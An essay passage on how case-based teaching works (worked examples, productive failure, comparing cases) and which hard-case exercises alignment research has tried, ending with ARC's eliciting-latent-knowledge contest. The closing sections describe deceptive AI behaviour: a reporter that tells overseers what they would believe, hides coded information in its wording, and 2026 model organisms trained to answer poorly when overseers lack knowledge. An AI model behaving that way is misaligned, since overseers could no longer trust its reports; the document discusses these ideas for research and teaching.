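In 2008 Tilburg University added weekly worked examples to a four-week property law course, each followed by a similar case for students to solve themselves. The pass rate rose to 51%, from 35% the year before. For part of the exam, students had to combine ideas they had studied in separate examples, which is a somewhat harder test of transfer than the scooter. But the two years had different students and different exams, so the examples may not explain the whole increase.

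In another of Nievelstein's experiments, first-year students practised with either the whole civil code or just the twelve articles they needed, and then everyone took the test with the whole code. Those who had practised with the short version averaged 23, while the others averaged 13. This suggests giving newcomers to alignment a small packet of relevant results at first. They would still need the full, messy set of results later, to practise noticing what is missing.

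In 2009, Rourke and Sweller found a worked example effect when they taught students to recognise designers' styles. Rourke had proposed the approach in *Cognitive Load Theory, Visual Literacy and Teaching Design History* because students who look at objects without direction often don't discover what matters. Style is hard to define, but each object has a known designer, so the teacher knows the right answer. The result therefore supports using examples to teach people what to notice, but it is weaker evidence about choices on which experts disagree.

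A later study, *Using worked examples to support problem solving of legal cases* (Costley, Gorbunova and colleagues, 2024), compared graduate law students who solved problems before instruction with those who received instruction first. The group that began with problems did better on all three of the study's measures of legal evaluation. This seems to favor trying the problem first, but the case-solving itself included worked examples, so the study concerns when to give the lesson and doesn't show that graduates learn more without a model to follow.

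### The argument over guidance

In *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work*, Kirschner, Sweller and Clark (2006) extended the case for worked examples into a much broader attack on teaching with little guidance. They argued that half a century of experiments favoured strong guidance, and they counted problem-based learning, discovery learning and inquiry-based teaching among the failures. Cindy Hmelo-Silver, Ravit Golan Duncan and Clark Chinn replied in 2007. They agreed that beginners need guidance but argued that problem-based learning provides it.

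Much of this disagreement is about how to define guidance. In the tutorial on the woman with swollen ankles, somebody had chosen the case and a tutor guided the discussion. Hmelo-Silver and colleagues would call that a good deal of guidance. Kirschner and colleagues would reply that the students still had to find the explanation for themselves. Clark, Kirschner and Sweller (2012) later described their opponents as favouring "unguided or partly guided segments". That wording covers the tutorial, but it also commits them to the stronger claim that even partial guidance is worse than full guidance.

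The factual disagreement is over whether working out part of a solution teaches learners anything that reading it wouldn't. Kirschner and colleagues expect searching for a solution to waste working memory. Hmelo-Silver and colleagues expect it to help students use their knowledge flexibly and learn independently. Comparisons between medical schools can't settle this, because conventional lectures aren't worked examples and problem-based schools also change the tutors, the timetable and the reading.

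The two sides also care about different results. People who want students to know the science worry about weaker basic science scores, while people who want students to handle new patients look first at tests of application. Tests of application matter more for research judgment, which favours Hmelo-Silver's choice of evidence but doesn't show that an unaided search is the best way to develop that judgment.

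Kirschner and colleagues make a stronger argument when they warn against confusing how experts work with how people learn to do that work. Alignment researchers face open problems with no solution to consult, but a newcomer may not learn best by starting that way.

### Failing before the lesson

Manu Kapur, a learning scientist, tests the factual question more directly with a method called productive failure. Students first attempt a problem that they almost certainly can't solve, and then the teacher explains the solution. *Productive Failure* (Kapur and Roll, 2023) describes an experiment with 133 ninth-grade students in Singapore who had not yet learned about standard deviation.

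In the productive failure classes, students saw how many goals three football strikers had scored in each of 20 years. They had forty minutes to invent a formula for consistency and say which player was the most consistent. Each striker averaged 14 goals a year and ranged from 9 to 19, so neither the average nor the range distinguishes them. The standard formula takes each year's distance from the average:

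standard deviation = √(sum of (goals − 14)² / 20)

This gives 2.4 for Backhand, 2.6 for Arwen and 3.4 for Right, so Backhand is the most consistent. A group that doesn't know the formula might instead add up the year-to-year changes, which gives 54, 84 and 91. This method also picks Backhand, but it makes Arwen look almost as erratic as Right because Arwen's good and bad years alternate. Working out why this is misleading prepares students to understand what the standard formula does.

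The groups produced about six ideas each, and none found the standard formula. The teacher then compared their ideas, explained the formula and set more problems. In the other classes, the same teacher began with the formula and worked examples, and students tried the striker problem afterwards. The next day, both sets of students calculated standard deviations about equally well. The students who tried the problem first did better at explaining why the formula has its form, and at problems on a related idea they hadn't been taught. Kapur compared whole classes, so other differences between the classes could explain some of these results.

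In a 2021 meta-analysis, Sinha and Kapur combined 166 comparisons between trying a problem before instruction and receiving instruction first, covering more than 12,000 people. Trying the problem first improved understanding and transfer by 0.36 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.51) but made almost no difference to how well students carried out procedures (−0.03). Sinha and Kapur also estimated the effect on understanding and transfer at 0.87 after correcting for publication bias. The 0.36 figure is safer, because it is odd for such a correction to more than double an effect, and their correction method uses only statistically significant results.

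The benefit of trying the problem first was larger when students actually produced several solutions, when they worked in groups, and when the teacher built the explanation on their attempts and discussed it with them. In the studies that followed Kapur's design most closely, the effect reached 0.58. However, those studies also tended to last longer and to compare whole classes, so the design may not explain all of the difference. Children in the second to fifth grades did slightly better with instruction first.

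An exception that is especially important for alignment is that attempting the problem first worked less well than instruction for general skills, such as learning to change only one thing at a time in an experiment. This may be because students can't tell that they have failed. If a student makes a ramp both steeper and smoother, the ball still rolls farther, so the student sees no sign that the experiment was bad. Students can more easily spot a bad formula for consistency, because they already have a rough idea of which striker is steady. Most students in Carter Racing can't tell that they have made a mistake until the teacher shows them the other races.

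Kapur and Roll acknowledge the weaker results for general skills and say there is little evidence outside science and mathematics. They also advise teachers to use productive failure only for three to five big ideas a semester.

### Which order suits whom

The two sets of experiments conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly make different comparisons. Students who attempted the cases in Nievelstein's experiment apparently never received the solution, whereas everyone in Kapur's eventually did. Neither set supports leaving learners with a hard problem and no explanation afterwards.

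Studies conflict on whether learners should study a worked solution or try the problem first. *Examples, practice problems, or both* (van Harsel, Hoogerheide and colleagues, 2020) cites a small meta-analysis in which studying an example and then solving a problem beat the reverse order, with an effect size of 0.35. That is almost exactly the size of Kapur's advantage for attempting the problem first. The likely reason for the conflict is that nearly all the studies in the meta-analysis taught and tested procedures, while Kapur's advantage is in understanding and transfer. The example-first advantage also isn't very stable, since several of the studies found no difference between the two orders.

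A beginner in alignment has to learn procedures as well as judgment, so it makes sense to start with a worked example. The example could use the probe that seemed to detect lies but may have been detecting the instruction to lie, and show which comparison would separate the two. The learner would then try a case with a similar flaw, with the last steps of the solution left blank, and after that a whole case alone. Removing support gradually like this works well in mathematics and other structured subjects.

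Beginners can still try some problems first, provided they can see for themselves where their attempt goes wrong. A teacher could ask them to invent a score for a model's honesty and apply it to a model that answers "I don't know" to everything. If that model gets full marks, the learners will know the score is flawed and will probably be more interested in how researchers have dealt with the problem.

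An experienced researcher should usually attempt the case first, because they know enough to think of several options and to understand why some are worse. Glöckner and colleagues found that advanced law students' gains from practice exams shrank only slightly as they took more, so practice can stay useful for a long time. But the results for third-year students in Nievelstein's experiment are a good reason to follow the attempt with a full written solution, not just a verdict. The researcher's experience also has to be in the subject of the case. Someone who has spent five years studying the inner workings of networks may be a beginner at designing tests of dangerous capabilities, and should probably start that topic with a worked solution.

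No experiment has compared these orders with working researchers, so a programme should treat them as provisional. Learners can't attempt a case blind after reading its solution, so with a small collection it makes sense to use the cases with one clear lesson as worked examples and save the ones that divide experts for learners to attempt.

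## Does judgment practised on one case carry over to the next?

Whichever order a teacher chooses, learners later have to apply the lesson to research that looks nothing like the case they studied. People often fail to do this, even a few minutes after reading a solution that would help them.

### The general and the tumour

Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave students a problem about a patient with a stomach tumour that surgeons can't remove. A ray strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue on the way to it, while a weaker ray would harm neither. One solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that their effects add up only there. This solution occurred to 8% of the students who had read nothing else first.

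Other students first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead there, but all have mines that explode only under a large force. The general splits the army into small groups, which take different roads and arrive together. When Gick and Holyoak told students to use this story, 76% found at least part of the ray solution.

In a later experiment, 27 students memorized the general's story along with two irrelevant ones, supposedly as a memory test, and then tried the tumour problem after a short break. Of the 12 who were told that one of the stories might help, 11 solved it, compared with 3 of the 15 who got no hint. Two of those three said they hadn't thought of using the stories. Both groups remembered the general's story about equally well, so the difficulty was noticing that it applied. Bauernschmidt later replicated the effect of the hint in *Analogical problem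 solving and prospective memory*.

The memory test may have made transfer look harder than it is. Gick and Holyoak suggest that students who concentrate on a story's wording store it in too much detail to see what it shares with another problem. Learners on a course would expect to use the cases. But even when students had only the general's story to remember, 43% found the solution before the hint and 76% after it. Students who had already spent ten minutes on the tumour problem before reading the story were no more likely to see the connection. This suggests that a researcher stuck on a project may also fail to recognize the answer in a collection of cases.

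People can also carry over a bad idea. In another of these experiments, students had to solve the general's problem themselves, and 24 of them suggested sending small groups one after another down a single road. Ten of the 24 then proposed spreading the rays out over time, which fails because the healthy tissue still gets the same dose as the tumour. Only 3 of the other 21 students proposed this. Students who read the general's solution also offered fewer alternatives to aiming several rays at the tumour, about 1.2 each, compared with 2.1 for students who read no story. A learner who has just studied a case about a missing control might find a missing control in the next project and stop looking for other problems.

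According to *Reviving inert knowledge* (Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2009), people are reminded of an earlier situation mostly by surface similarities, such as similar characters and settings. Someone who has done the Carter Racing case will probably remember it when a colleague mentions the space shuttle. They may not remember it when they are reading only the conversations in which a model lied, which is when it would help.

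### Comparing two cases

The best-supported remedy is to give learners two cases with the same structure and ask what they have in common. A teacher could pair the general with a fire chief who has people throw buckets of water at a blaze from all sides at once. Comparing the stories strips away details like soldiers and water and leaves the idea of many weak forces arriving together from different directions. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) suggest that people may find such a general rule easier to apply to a new problem than either example it came from.

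Some of the most practical tests come from business schools, where students often learn negotiation from cases. One strategy in this research is the contingent contract. If a supplier is sure that a machine will arrive by June and the buyer doubts it, they can agree on a price that falls if the machine is late. In *Analogical Encoding Facilitates Knowledge Transfer in Negotiation*, Loewenstein, Thompson and Gentner (1999) gave business students two cases that illustrated the same strategy. Students who drew an analogy between the cases were nearly three times as likely to use the strategy in their own negotiation as those who received the same cases separately.

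*Analogical Learning in Negotiation Teams* (2003), a follow-up with teams, also included people with no training. Teams that compared the two cases were more likely to use the strategy face to face with a new opponent. Teams that analysed the cases separately did no better than people with no training. This is a serious warning for courses that teach from cases, since most take them one at a time, although the study covered only one strategy and two cases.

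Alfieri, Nokes-Malach and Schunn (2013), in *Learning Through Case Comparisons*, combined 57 experiments in many subjects, with 336 test results between them. On average, comparing cases improved learning by 0.50 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.56). The benefit depended a good deal on what the other group did and on how the researchers taught and tested:

| Condition | Advantage of comparing cases (d) |
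|---|---|
| Other group studied the same cases one after another | 0.37 |
| Other group had lectures or ordinary problem solving | 0.49 |
| Other group studied only one of the cases | 0.92 |
| Teacher stated the principle before the comparison | 0.37 |
| Teacher never stated the principle | 0.47 |
| Teacher stated the principle after the comparison | 1.18 |
| Test came immediately | 0.57 |
| Test came on a later day | 0.22 |
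| Learners could apply the lesson unchanged | 0.52 |
| Learners had to adapt the lesson | 0.34 |

The fairest estimate of the effect of comparison itself is 0.37, because both groups saw the same material. The average effect was only 0.22 on the later tests, which would be the most relevant to a research programme. With an effect of 0.22, the average learner who compared cases would outscore about 59% of those who did not.

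The 1.18 effect for explaining the principle afterwards is probably too high. It rests on 29 test results, and three of the experiments behind it come from one 1998 paper with unusually large effects, between about 1.5 and 1.8. Still, the direction agrees with Kapur's finding that students understand more when the explanation follows their own attempt. Oates (2008), in *Legal Writing*, arranged an article about law teaching in this order. Readers analyse some data, then get a lecture on transfer, then apply it to a new task.

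Alfieri and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and more experienced people in how much comparing cases helped them. In one of the experiments, professional management consultants were taught about contingent contracts. Comparison may therefore suit working researchers better than worked examples, which tend to become less useful as people learn more.

### Doctors who do well on one patient

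In *Medical Problem Solving* (1978), Arthur Elstein, Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka used simulated patients to measure how well doctors reason. They found that a doctor's success on one case predicted little about the next, a pattern that researchers now call case specificity. If good doctors had a general skill at solving problems, the same people should have done well on every case.

Later studies often found correlations of only about 0.1 to 0.3 between scores on different cases. At 0.2, and with scores that follow a bell curve, a doctor who beats the average on one case has this chance of beating it on the next:

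1/2 + arcsin(0.2)/π ≈ 56%

The usual explanation is that judgment depends on knowledge. A doctor who has seen a lot of heart failure will handle the woman with swollen ankles well, but may be lost with a rash. Norman (2005) reviews research in which experienced doctors formed no more hypotheses than novices, and formed them no faster, but their hypotheses were better. The accuracy of these early hypotheses strongly predicted whether the doctors reached the right diagnosis. A doctor who barely knows a disease seems unlikely to form good early hypotheses about it.

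Another possible explanation, raised by Kreiter in *Case Specificity*, is that the pattern comes partly from measurement error, since examiners score vague skills with checklists and ratings. Suppose doctors' real abilities on two cases correlate at 0.5, but only 40% of the variation in scores on each case reflects real differences between doctors. The scores would then correlate at only 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and examiners using one or two cases would hardly see that doctors have a fairly general skill.

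Both explanations are probably right to some extent. *The impact of case specificity and generalisable skills on clinical performance* (2008) attributes about half of the variation it could explain to skills that apply across cases. If knowledge matters more than noise, an alignment researcher who gets good at cases about probes will need a separate set for tests of dangerous capabilities, but if noise matters more, practice on probes may help more widely than a short test would suggest. Either way, a teacher shouldn't conclude much about someone's judgment from one brilliant answer, and a reliable test needs many more cases than an afternoon of teaching does.

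### Reflecting on a diagnosis

Sílvia Mamede and Henk Schmidt have tested a more deliberate way of working through cases, called structured reflection. The student reads the case and writes down a first diagnosis, then lists the findings that support it, those that count against it, and those that would be expected if it were true but are missing. The student does the same for alternative diagnoses, then ranks all the diagnoses.

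A student who suspects that the breathless woman has anaemia would list her trouble on the stairs as evidence for it and her waking at night as evidence against it. A missing finding might be pale skin, which nobody has mentioned. Listing the missing findings is the most useful part for research, because people rarely think to look for what isn't there. The groups that decide to race in the Carter Racing case fail to look for it too.

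In a 2008 experiment, Mamede, Schmidt and a colleague found that reflection helped doctors in specialist training diagnose complex cases but made no difference on simple ones. In 2014, Mamede and colleagues tested whether reflection also helps people learn. They had 110 fourth-year medical students practise on a few cases. Some students used structured reflection, some gave a single diagnosis, and some gave several. A week later, the students who had reflected were more accurate on new patients with the same diseases. They were also more accurate on diseases they hadn't practised, but by a smaller margin. Those diseases were plausible alternatives in the practice cases, so the students had probably considered some of them already. The experiment therefore shows transfer only to closely related diseases.

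Like Braun and colleagues, Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018) found no improvement when they tested 185 students in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*. They measured how well students diagnosed the cases in front of them, whereas the 2014 trial measured how well students diagnosed new cases a week later, so both results could be right. Reflection may do little to help a student solve a case they lack the knowledge for, but still help them remember more from it.

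Schmidt and Mamede, the method's main advocates, concluded in *How to improve the teaching of clinical reasoning* (2015) that there was not yet enough research to choose between the available teaching approaches.

### Two years of graduate school

The most encouraging evidence of broad transfer comes from much longer training. *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, 1988) compared first-year and third-year graduate students of psychology, medicine, law and chemistry at the University of Michigan. The students answered questions about research and everyday life that had little to do with their courses.

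One question presented a claim that bald eagles were becoming more common, based on an annual bird count that had reported 35% more sightings. A good answer is that sightings of other birds matter too, because if those also rose, there may just have been more people watching. Another question described a student choosing between two colleges. The student's friends liked one and had serious doubts about the other, but the student's one-day visits gave the opposite impression. The friends' long experience should count for more than a single day at each college.

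Third-year psychology students did far better than first-years on these questions about statistics and research methods. The reported test statistics imply an effect size of about 1.3 for psychology and about 0.46 for medicine. Law and chemistry students showed no significant gain. Lehman and colleagues also retested many of the first-years two years later and found the same pattern, so the result doesn't depend on comparing two different intakes. They tested a separate group of medical students twice and found that retaking the test didn't by itself raise scores.

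They attribute the difference to what each field teaches. Psychologists and doctors constantly deal with causes that only sometimes produce an effect, and with groups that differ in more ways than one. Chemists can control their experiments much more tightly. A replication at the University of California, Los Angeles supports this explanation, because psychology students in areas closer to natural science, such as physiological psychology, improved little.

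The students chose their own fields, so those who chose psychology might have been readier to learn this kind of reasoning. But the students whom Lehman and colleagues followed up had started with similar scores on these questions. The null result for chemistry is weaker, since only 18 chemistry students took the second test. And people answering a question on paper at least know that there is something to think about, whereas Gick and Holyoak's students had to be told.

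Alignment resembles psychology more than chemistry in this respect, because a model's behaviour usually has several possible causes, so it is reasonable to hope that practice with confounded experiments would carry over to new ones. The psychology students, however, practised for two years and were also taught the rules explicitly. Shorter teaching can work for at least some rules. Lehman and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which a brief lesson on why small samples mislead improved people's reasoning about subjects the lesson hadn't covered. But an entire course in formal logic didn't help people with a simple logical puzzle.

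### Pairing alignment cases

Alignment cases should therefore come in pairs, at least at first. A teacher could pair the apparent cure for emergent misalignment, where the safe answers were longer than the risky ones, with the lie-detecting probe, where every lie followed an instruction to lie. Learners would work on both and write down what the two mistakes have in common. The teacher would then state the principle that researchers should list everything else that differs between the groups before attributing a result to the cause they care about.

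A week later, the same learners might read that a new model gives more honest answers than the old one, with a passing mention that the testers had also rewritten the questions. The case should include no hint that it belongs with the other two, because a working researcher won't get one.

Pairs could also teach differences, for example by matching an anomaly that led to a discovery with a similar one that turned out to be noise. Alfieri and colleagues found that looking for similarities worked better than looking for differences, but the result for differences alone came from a single experiment. Dropping contrasting pairs on that basis would be a mistake, because telling a real anomaly from noise is a large part of research judgment.

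No experiment has established how many cases a programme needs. If each principle takes two cases to compare and one to try later, eight principles would take 24 cases. That is a rough minimum, and the cases for each principle should come from different parts of alignment, so that learners don't associate hidden differences only with probes. The set also needs some cases where the familiar suspicion is wrong. If every change in the wording of a question turns out to explain the result, learners will soon give that answer without checking.

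## Which hard-case exercises has alignment already tried?

Some of the material for a set of hard cases already exists. Since 2021, alignment researchers have written lists of practice problems, offered prizes for ideas on one open problem, and run workshops built around puzzles and games. Nobody appears to have compared people who did any of these exercises with similar people who didn't. The prize contest and the workshops produced some figures, such as how many proposals won and how often participants' predictions failed. For the problem lists, the propose-and-break exercise and the exercises in university courses, the only evidence, if any, is testimony from organisers and users.

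### Two lists of problems

In 2022 Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, published *Alignment research exercises*, a few dozen problems for people who already knew the basics of the field. Ngo rated the difficulty of each problem from one to three stars, but hadn't tried them all and warned that the ratings could be well off.

Many of the problems have a definite answer. In one, 1,000 people own a left shoe each, 1,001 own a right shoe each, and a pair sells for $10. The learner must divide the money so that no group could do better by breaking away. The only such division gives each left-shoe owner $10 and the others nothing, because there is always a spare right shoe. This is good practice in game theory, but it isn't a hard case, since informed people would agree on the answer.

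A two-star item comes closer: "Explain why cooperative inverse reinforcement learning doesn't solve the alignment problem." In this approach, a person and a robot both aim to satisfy the person's preferences, but only the person knows what they are, so the robot infers them from what the person does. A good answer must notice that the approach assumes a robot that already has the right aim. It doesn't explain how to train one, and real training might produce a robot that pursues something else. A better answer would add that the robot needs an accurate idea of how people's actions reflect their preferences. If it assumes that people never act against their own wishes, it will conclude that someone who relapses into smoking wanted to smoke all along.

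Ngo linked to an answer for this item, but one reader couldn't see its relevance and suggested instead that the method solves only the part of alignment concerned with learning from a teacher. A learner working alone would have had trouble telling which answer was better.

In another item, Ngo uses an old experiment in which a biologist kept flour beetles in separate groups and selected in favour of the smaller groups. Ngo asks learners to predict whether the beetles evolved to limit their own breeding. The beetles instead ate more of each other's eggs and larvae. Ngo then asks whether a particular bias affected the prediction. The item works well because learners commit to a prediction before seeing the result, and the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. It also has a lesson for alignment, since the selection produced small groups in a way few people would have wanted.

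Some of the items have gone out of date:

- Two ask learners to get a long-term plan from OpenAI's models and to find the hardest task for which a model can also carry out every step. Ngo's example of such a step is writing a poem. Models now complete long software tasks as agents, so the exercise no longer finds the edge of what they can do.
- A three-star item asks for an entry to a prize contest that closed in February 2022.
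- One sends learners to a web version of OpenAI's debate game, and another to a model by Ajeya Cotra for forecasting when AI would transform the economy, which needs new inputs after the progress since then.

In one item, learners say which sudden shifts in AI abilities they expect in the near future. The item has become more useful over time, because a teacher could now supply the evidence available in 2022, ask for predictions, and compare them with what happened.

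A reader noticed that the list had nothing on the inner workings of neural networks and suggested asking learners to investigate some neurons. Ngo wanted such an exercise but thought this one too broad, because learners wouldn't know where to start or how much progress they were making. Anyone who turns a research project into a case will face the same problem.

Also in 2022, Vivek Hebbar, a mentor at SERI MATS, set problems for applicants. SERI MATS pairs newcomers with established alignment researchers, and anyone who wanted to work there with Hebbar and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had to answer the problems to apply. MIRI also offered prizes, probably of around $5,000, for excellent answers.

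In one problem, applicants have a computer with unlimited speed and memory and must design a system that makes as much diamond as possible in the universe. The instructions include "Write down every difficulty you notice, and don't gloss over anything."

With unlimited computing power, the system could simulate every plan and pick the best, so a good answer must focus on the difficulty of specifying what counts as diamond. If the designers reward the system when its cameras show diamond, it can put pictures in front of the cameras. If they define diamond as carbon atoms in a certain arrangement, they have to find the carbon atoms in the system's own model of the world, where nothing is labeled. A strong answer would also account for the fact that the computer is part of the universe it is changing, so a plan could alter the computer's own memory or sensors.

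Hebbar asked applicants to submit the difficulties they had noticed even if they had found no promising scheme. This is sensible for an unsolved problem, because a marker can grade answers against a list of points to notice. One person who recommended the problems was impressed by how well they got people to focus on core issues and put their confusions into words. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of applicants' answers with the quality of their later research. Even a strong link would show only that the problems can identify good researchers, not that they can train them.

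### Proposing a plan and breaking it

Another of Hebbar's problems asks applicants to pick an alignment proposal, spell out how it would fail, and suggest a repair. Lauro Langosco turned this pattern into a repeatable exercise in 2023. Researchers usually develop taste by testing their ideas against reality, but Langosco points out that nobody can yet test a plan for controlling an AI system that doesn't exist. The exercise tries to provide a substitute:

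1. As the builder, write down a plausible story of how people might avoid a catastrophe from advanced AI. It can be rough, and it can rely on policy as well as technology.
2. As the breaker, make the plan concrete and look for a critical flaw.
3. Repair the plan and break it again. If nobody can find a repair, start with a new plan.

Langosco's example begins with an oracle, an AI system that only makes predictions. The builder argues that an oracle would be valuable and safe, because it doesn't act in the world and so has no reason to work against anyone. The breaker asks what people would do with the oracle. If, six months later, a less careful laboratory builds an AI that does act, the first laboratory's caution won't have prevented a catastrophe.

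The builder then repairs the plan by having the oracle predict whether a particular research programme would have catastrophic results, warn people when another laboratory is close to building a dangerous system, and advise them on how to persuade that laboratory to stop.

The breaker could next object that the oracle now chooses advice for its effect on people, which is uncomfortably close to acting in the world. The most persuasive warning also might not be true, so the builder would have to explain how anyone could check it. Langosco admits that the first flaw is more obvious than most, but the example shows how an attractive word like "oracle" can keep people from asking what the system is for.

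Players can work alone, but Langosco recommends discussing the plan with others. Langosco also advises players to put aside what famous researchers think and rely on their own understanding. A reader suggested that breakers start by asking how an ordinary person could defeat the plan. If that fails, they can imagine a person who thinks ten times as fast and can make ten copies of themselves. This keeps the objection more specific than an appeal to a superintelligence that can do anything.

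Langosco ran an earlier version as a workshop and called the exercise the only way they knew to train big-picture intuitions about which solutions are promising. That opinion comes from using the exercise, but Langosco reports no results.

The exercise predates Langosco's version. The terms "builder" and "breaker" come from a 2021 report by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, who had described working in much the same way. John Wentworth runs a similar exercise, and Abram Demski's *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* gives another version.

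Demski treats the game as cooperative. Both players want a robust plan, but the builder mainly guards against rejecting good plans and the breaker against accepting bad ones. The most helpful counterexample therefore rules out many similar plans at once. Demski also warns readers not to mistake a breaker's objection for a forecast. A breaker who says that an AI might seize control of its own reward signal means only that the training doesn't rule it out.

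ARC's report used worst-case play, in which any possible counterexample defeats a plan, however unlikely it is. Demski points out that people can also play with probabilities. Suppose a plan rests on five independent assumptions, each 90% likely to hold. Its chance of success is

0.9⁵ ≈ 59%

If the breaker finds an objection that cuts one assumption to 50%, the chance falls to

0.9⁴ × 0.5 ≈ 33%

In probabilistic play, a plan that faces an objection is worse but might still be the best available. In worst-case play, the same objection would rule the plan out, and so would an objection with a one-in-a-million chance of mattering. Worst-case play is simpler to judge because players don't have to agree on probabilities. Probabilistic play is closer to most research decisions, where people must choose among plans that could all fail.

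One reader of Demski's post thought the game encourages people to respond to one speculative danger after another until they are exploring a tiny, contorted set of solutions. The reader gave the example of an AI rewarded for approaching a diamond. A breaker may object that the AI could learn to care about the reward instead of the diamond, and the builder might then invent a complicated scheme to prevent this. The reader thought it would be more sensible to test which training settings lead to which result. Demski replied that the builder is free to make that argument, so the problem may be how people play the game.

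The reader has identified a weakness for teaching, because a game made up only of arguments gives no practice in choosing an experiment. A teacher could reduce it by letting builders answer an objection by describing a test they would run and saying which result would change their mind.

### A contest on eliciting latent knowledge

The largest trial of a shared hard case began with ARC's report on the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). In its standard example, an AI system guards a diamond in a room. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what a camera in the room will show after a given series of actions. Some actions would let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The predictor may represent the theft internally, because forecasting the video requires modeling what happens in the room, but it outputs only the predicted video.

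Developers want to train a second part, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can train it only on questions whose answers they know, and two very different reporters would answer all of those correctly. One, the direct translator, reports what the predictor's internal state represents, and the other, the human simulator, reports what a person watching the video would believe.

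| What the camera shows | What happened | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Direct translator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond | It is safe | Yes | Yes |
| The diamond | A thief took it and faked the video | Yes | No |

The problem is to find a training method that produces the direct translator. Better marking doesn't help when the marks are already correct. Scott Alexander's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* illustrates this with a language model. If the people who write its training answers make no mistakes, training doesn't favor telling the truth over saying what people think is true.

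In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new training methods. The rules, set out in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, used a worst-case test. An entrant could earn at least $5,000 by proposing a method that survived every counterexample ARC had described so far, even if it didn't solve the problem. A more original or promising idea could earn up to $50,000. Besides attracting ideas, ARC said it wanted to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing. It answered questions, commented briefly on rough outlines, and said it might publish new counterexamples that later entries would have to address.

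Sam Marks won a prize for requiring the reporter to be continuous, meaning that small changes in the world should change its answers only a little. For example, a thief might raise a screen showing a fake video in front of the camera, faster in each of ten thefts. In the first nine, the camera catches the screen going up, so a viewer knows something is wrong. In the tenth, the screen goes up between two frames, and the viewer sees nothing unusual. The ninth and tenth thefts are almost identical, so a direct translator gives almost the same answers about both, but the human simulator says the diamond is gone in the ninth and safe in the tenth. A training method that penalised such jumps would seem to favour the direct translator.

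The method needs a way to measure small changes in the world, and the obvious one is to look for small changes in the predictor's internal state. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that stores its beliefs as something like sentences. Adding "not" to "the diamond is on its stand" barely changes the sentence but makes it describe a very different world. An honest reporter's answer would then have to change sharply too, and the method would penalize it. ARC gave the idea a prize because defeating it took a new assumption about how a predictor might work.

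This would make a good classroom case. The proposal is clever and easy to understand, and the flaw is in a step that many readers would accept without noticing.

### What the contest produced

In the first round, the Alignment Research Center evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded eight of those people a total of $70,000. Its *ELK prize results* gives a final count of 197 proposals. Of these, 32 (about one in six) won prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 received honorable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000.

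The organisers were pleased with the quality of the proposals but said they had underestimated how much they would converge. Most proposals explored approaches ARC had already considered, and about 90% fell into a handful of families. Of the 29 winning entries that ARC listed by family, 16 shared the basic idea of rewarding the reporter for answers that are useful to another AI. ARC replied that a dishonest reporter could pass the other AI the information it needs by hiding a code in its answers, for example in its choice of wording or in claims about things nobody can check.

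Entrants may have converged because the problem has only a few natural first ideas. They had also read the same long report, whose worked examples and counterexamples probably steered them toward similar solutions. This convergence helps teachers, because someone who has seen thirty answers to a case can prepare comments on most of the next hundred. But if everyone trained on the same cases, the field might produce fewer new ideas.

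Prizes are also a poor measure of research judgment. ARC said it made many fuzzy decisions, applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and didn't regard the lack of a prize as a consistent sign that an idea was bad. ARC didn't test entrants before and after the contest, so the results can't show how much anyone learned.

The evidence that people learned from ELK comes from participants' own accounts. One newcomer to the field said most of the value came from watching ARC propose strategies and break them. They also said that explaining why a strategy might produce a dishonest reporter helped them understand more deeply why alignment is hard. They estimated that at least 100 people, and quite possibly more than 500, had engaged with ELK, some of them at weekend retreats.

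The same participant complained that the report was long and dense, and that many people couldn't tell how ELK fitted into a larger plan or what would remain to be done if someone solved it. The participant also found the worst-case rule strange, since they would have preferred to rank proposals by how much each improved the chance of getting an honest reporter. They accepted that the contest might have reduced independent thinking, which would fit the convergence ARC saw.

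### What has happened to the problem since

Nobody has solved ELK in the worst case, but researchers now understand better why it is hard. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved that no training method based only on feedback about an AI's behaviour can guarantee an honest AI, even if the feedback is perfect. An AI that imitates the evaluation gives the same answers during training as an honest AI, so both get the same feedback. ARC had told entrants in 2022 that they would probably need to look inside the model, and that advice has held up well. The theorem leaves open whether training on behavioural feedback alone would usually produce an honest AI.

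Researchers can now also study the problem by experiment. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) trained models to give deliberately poor answers when they predict that the overseer doesn't know the right one, and to cooperate otherwise. The models keep their knowledge and resist attempts to extract it. A learner with a new idea could test it on these models, which no entrant in 2022 could do.

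Another recent method, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), trains a model with evaluators of varying quality and tells it how good each one is. The hope is that the model will then answer as if for an ideal evaluator. Some contest entrants suggested something similar, and ARC objected that the model might learn to predict what each evaluator would say, then behave badly when asked about one better than any in its training. A teacher could show learners the new method and ask whether the old objection still applies. This would be harder than the original contest because learners would have to recognise the counterexample in an unfamiliar setting.

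*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes an AI that must express its hidden assumptions in ordinary language. The paper calls this a partial remedy because it covers only knowledge the system can put into words.

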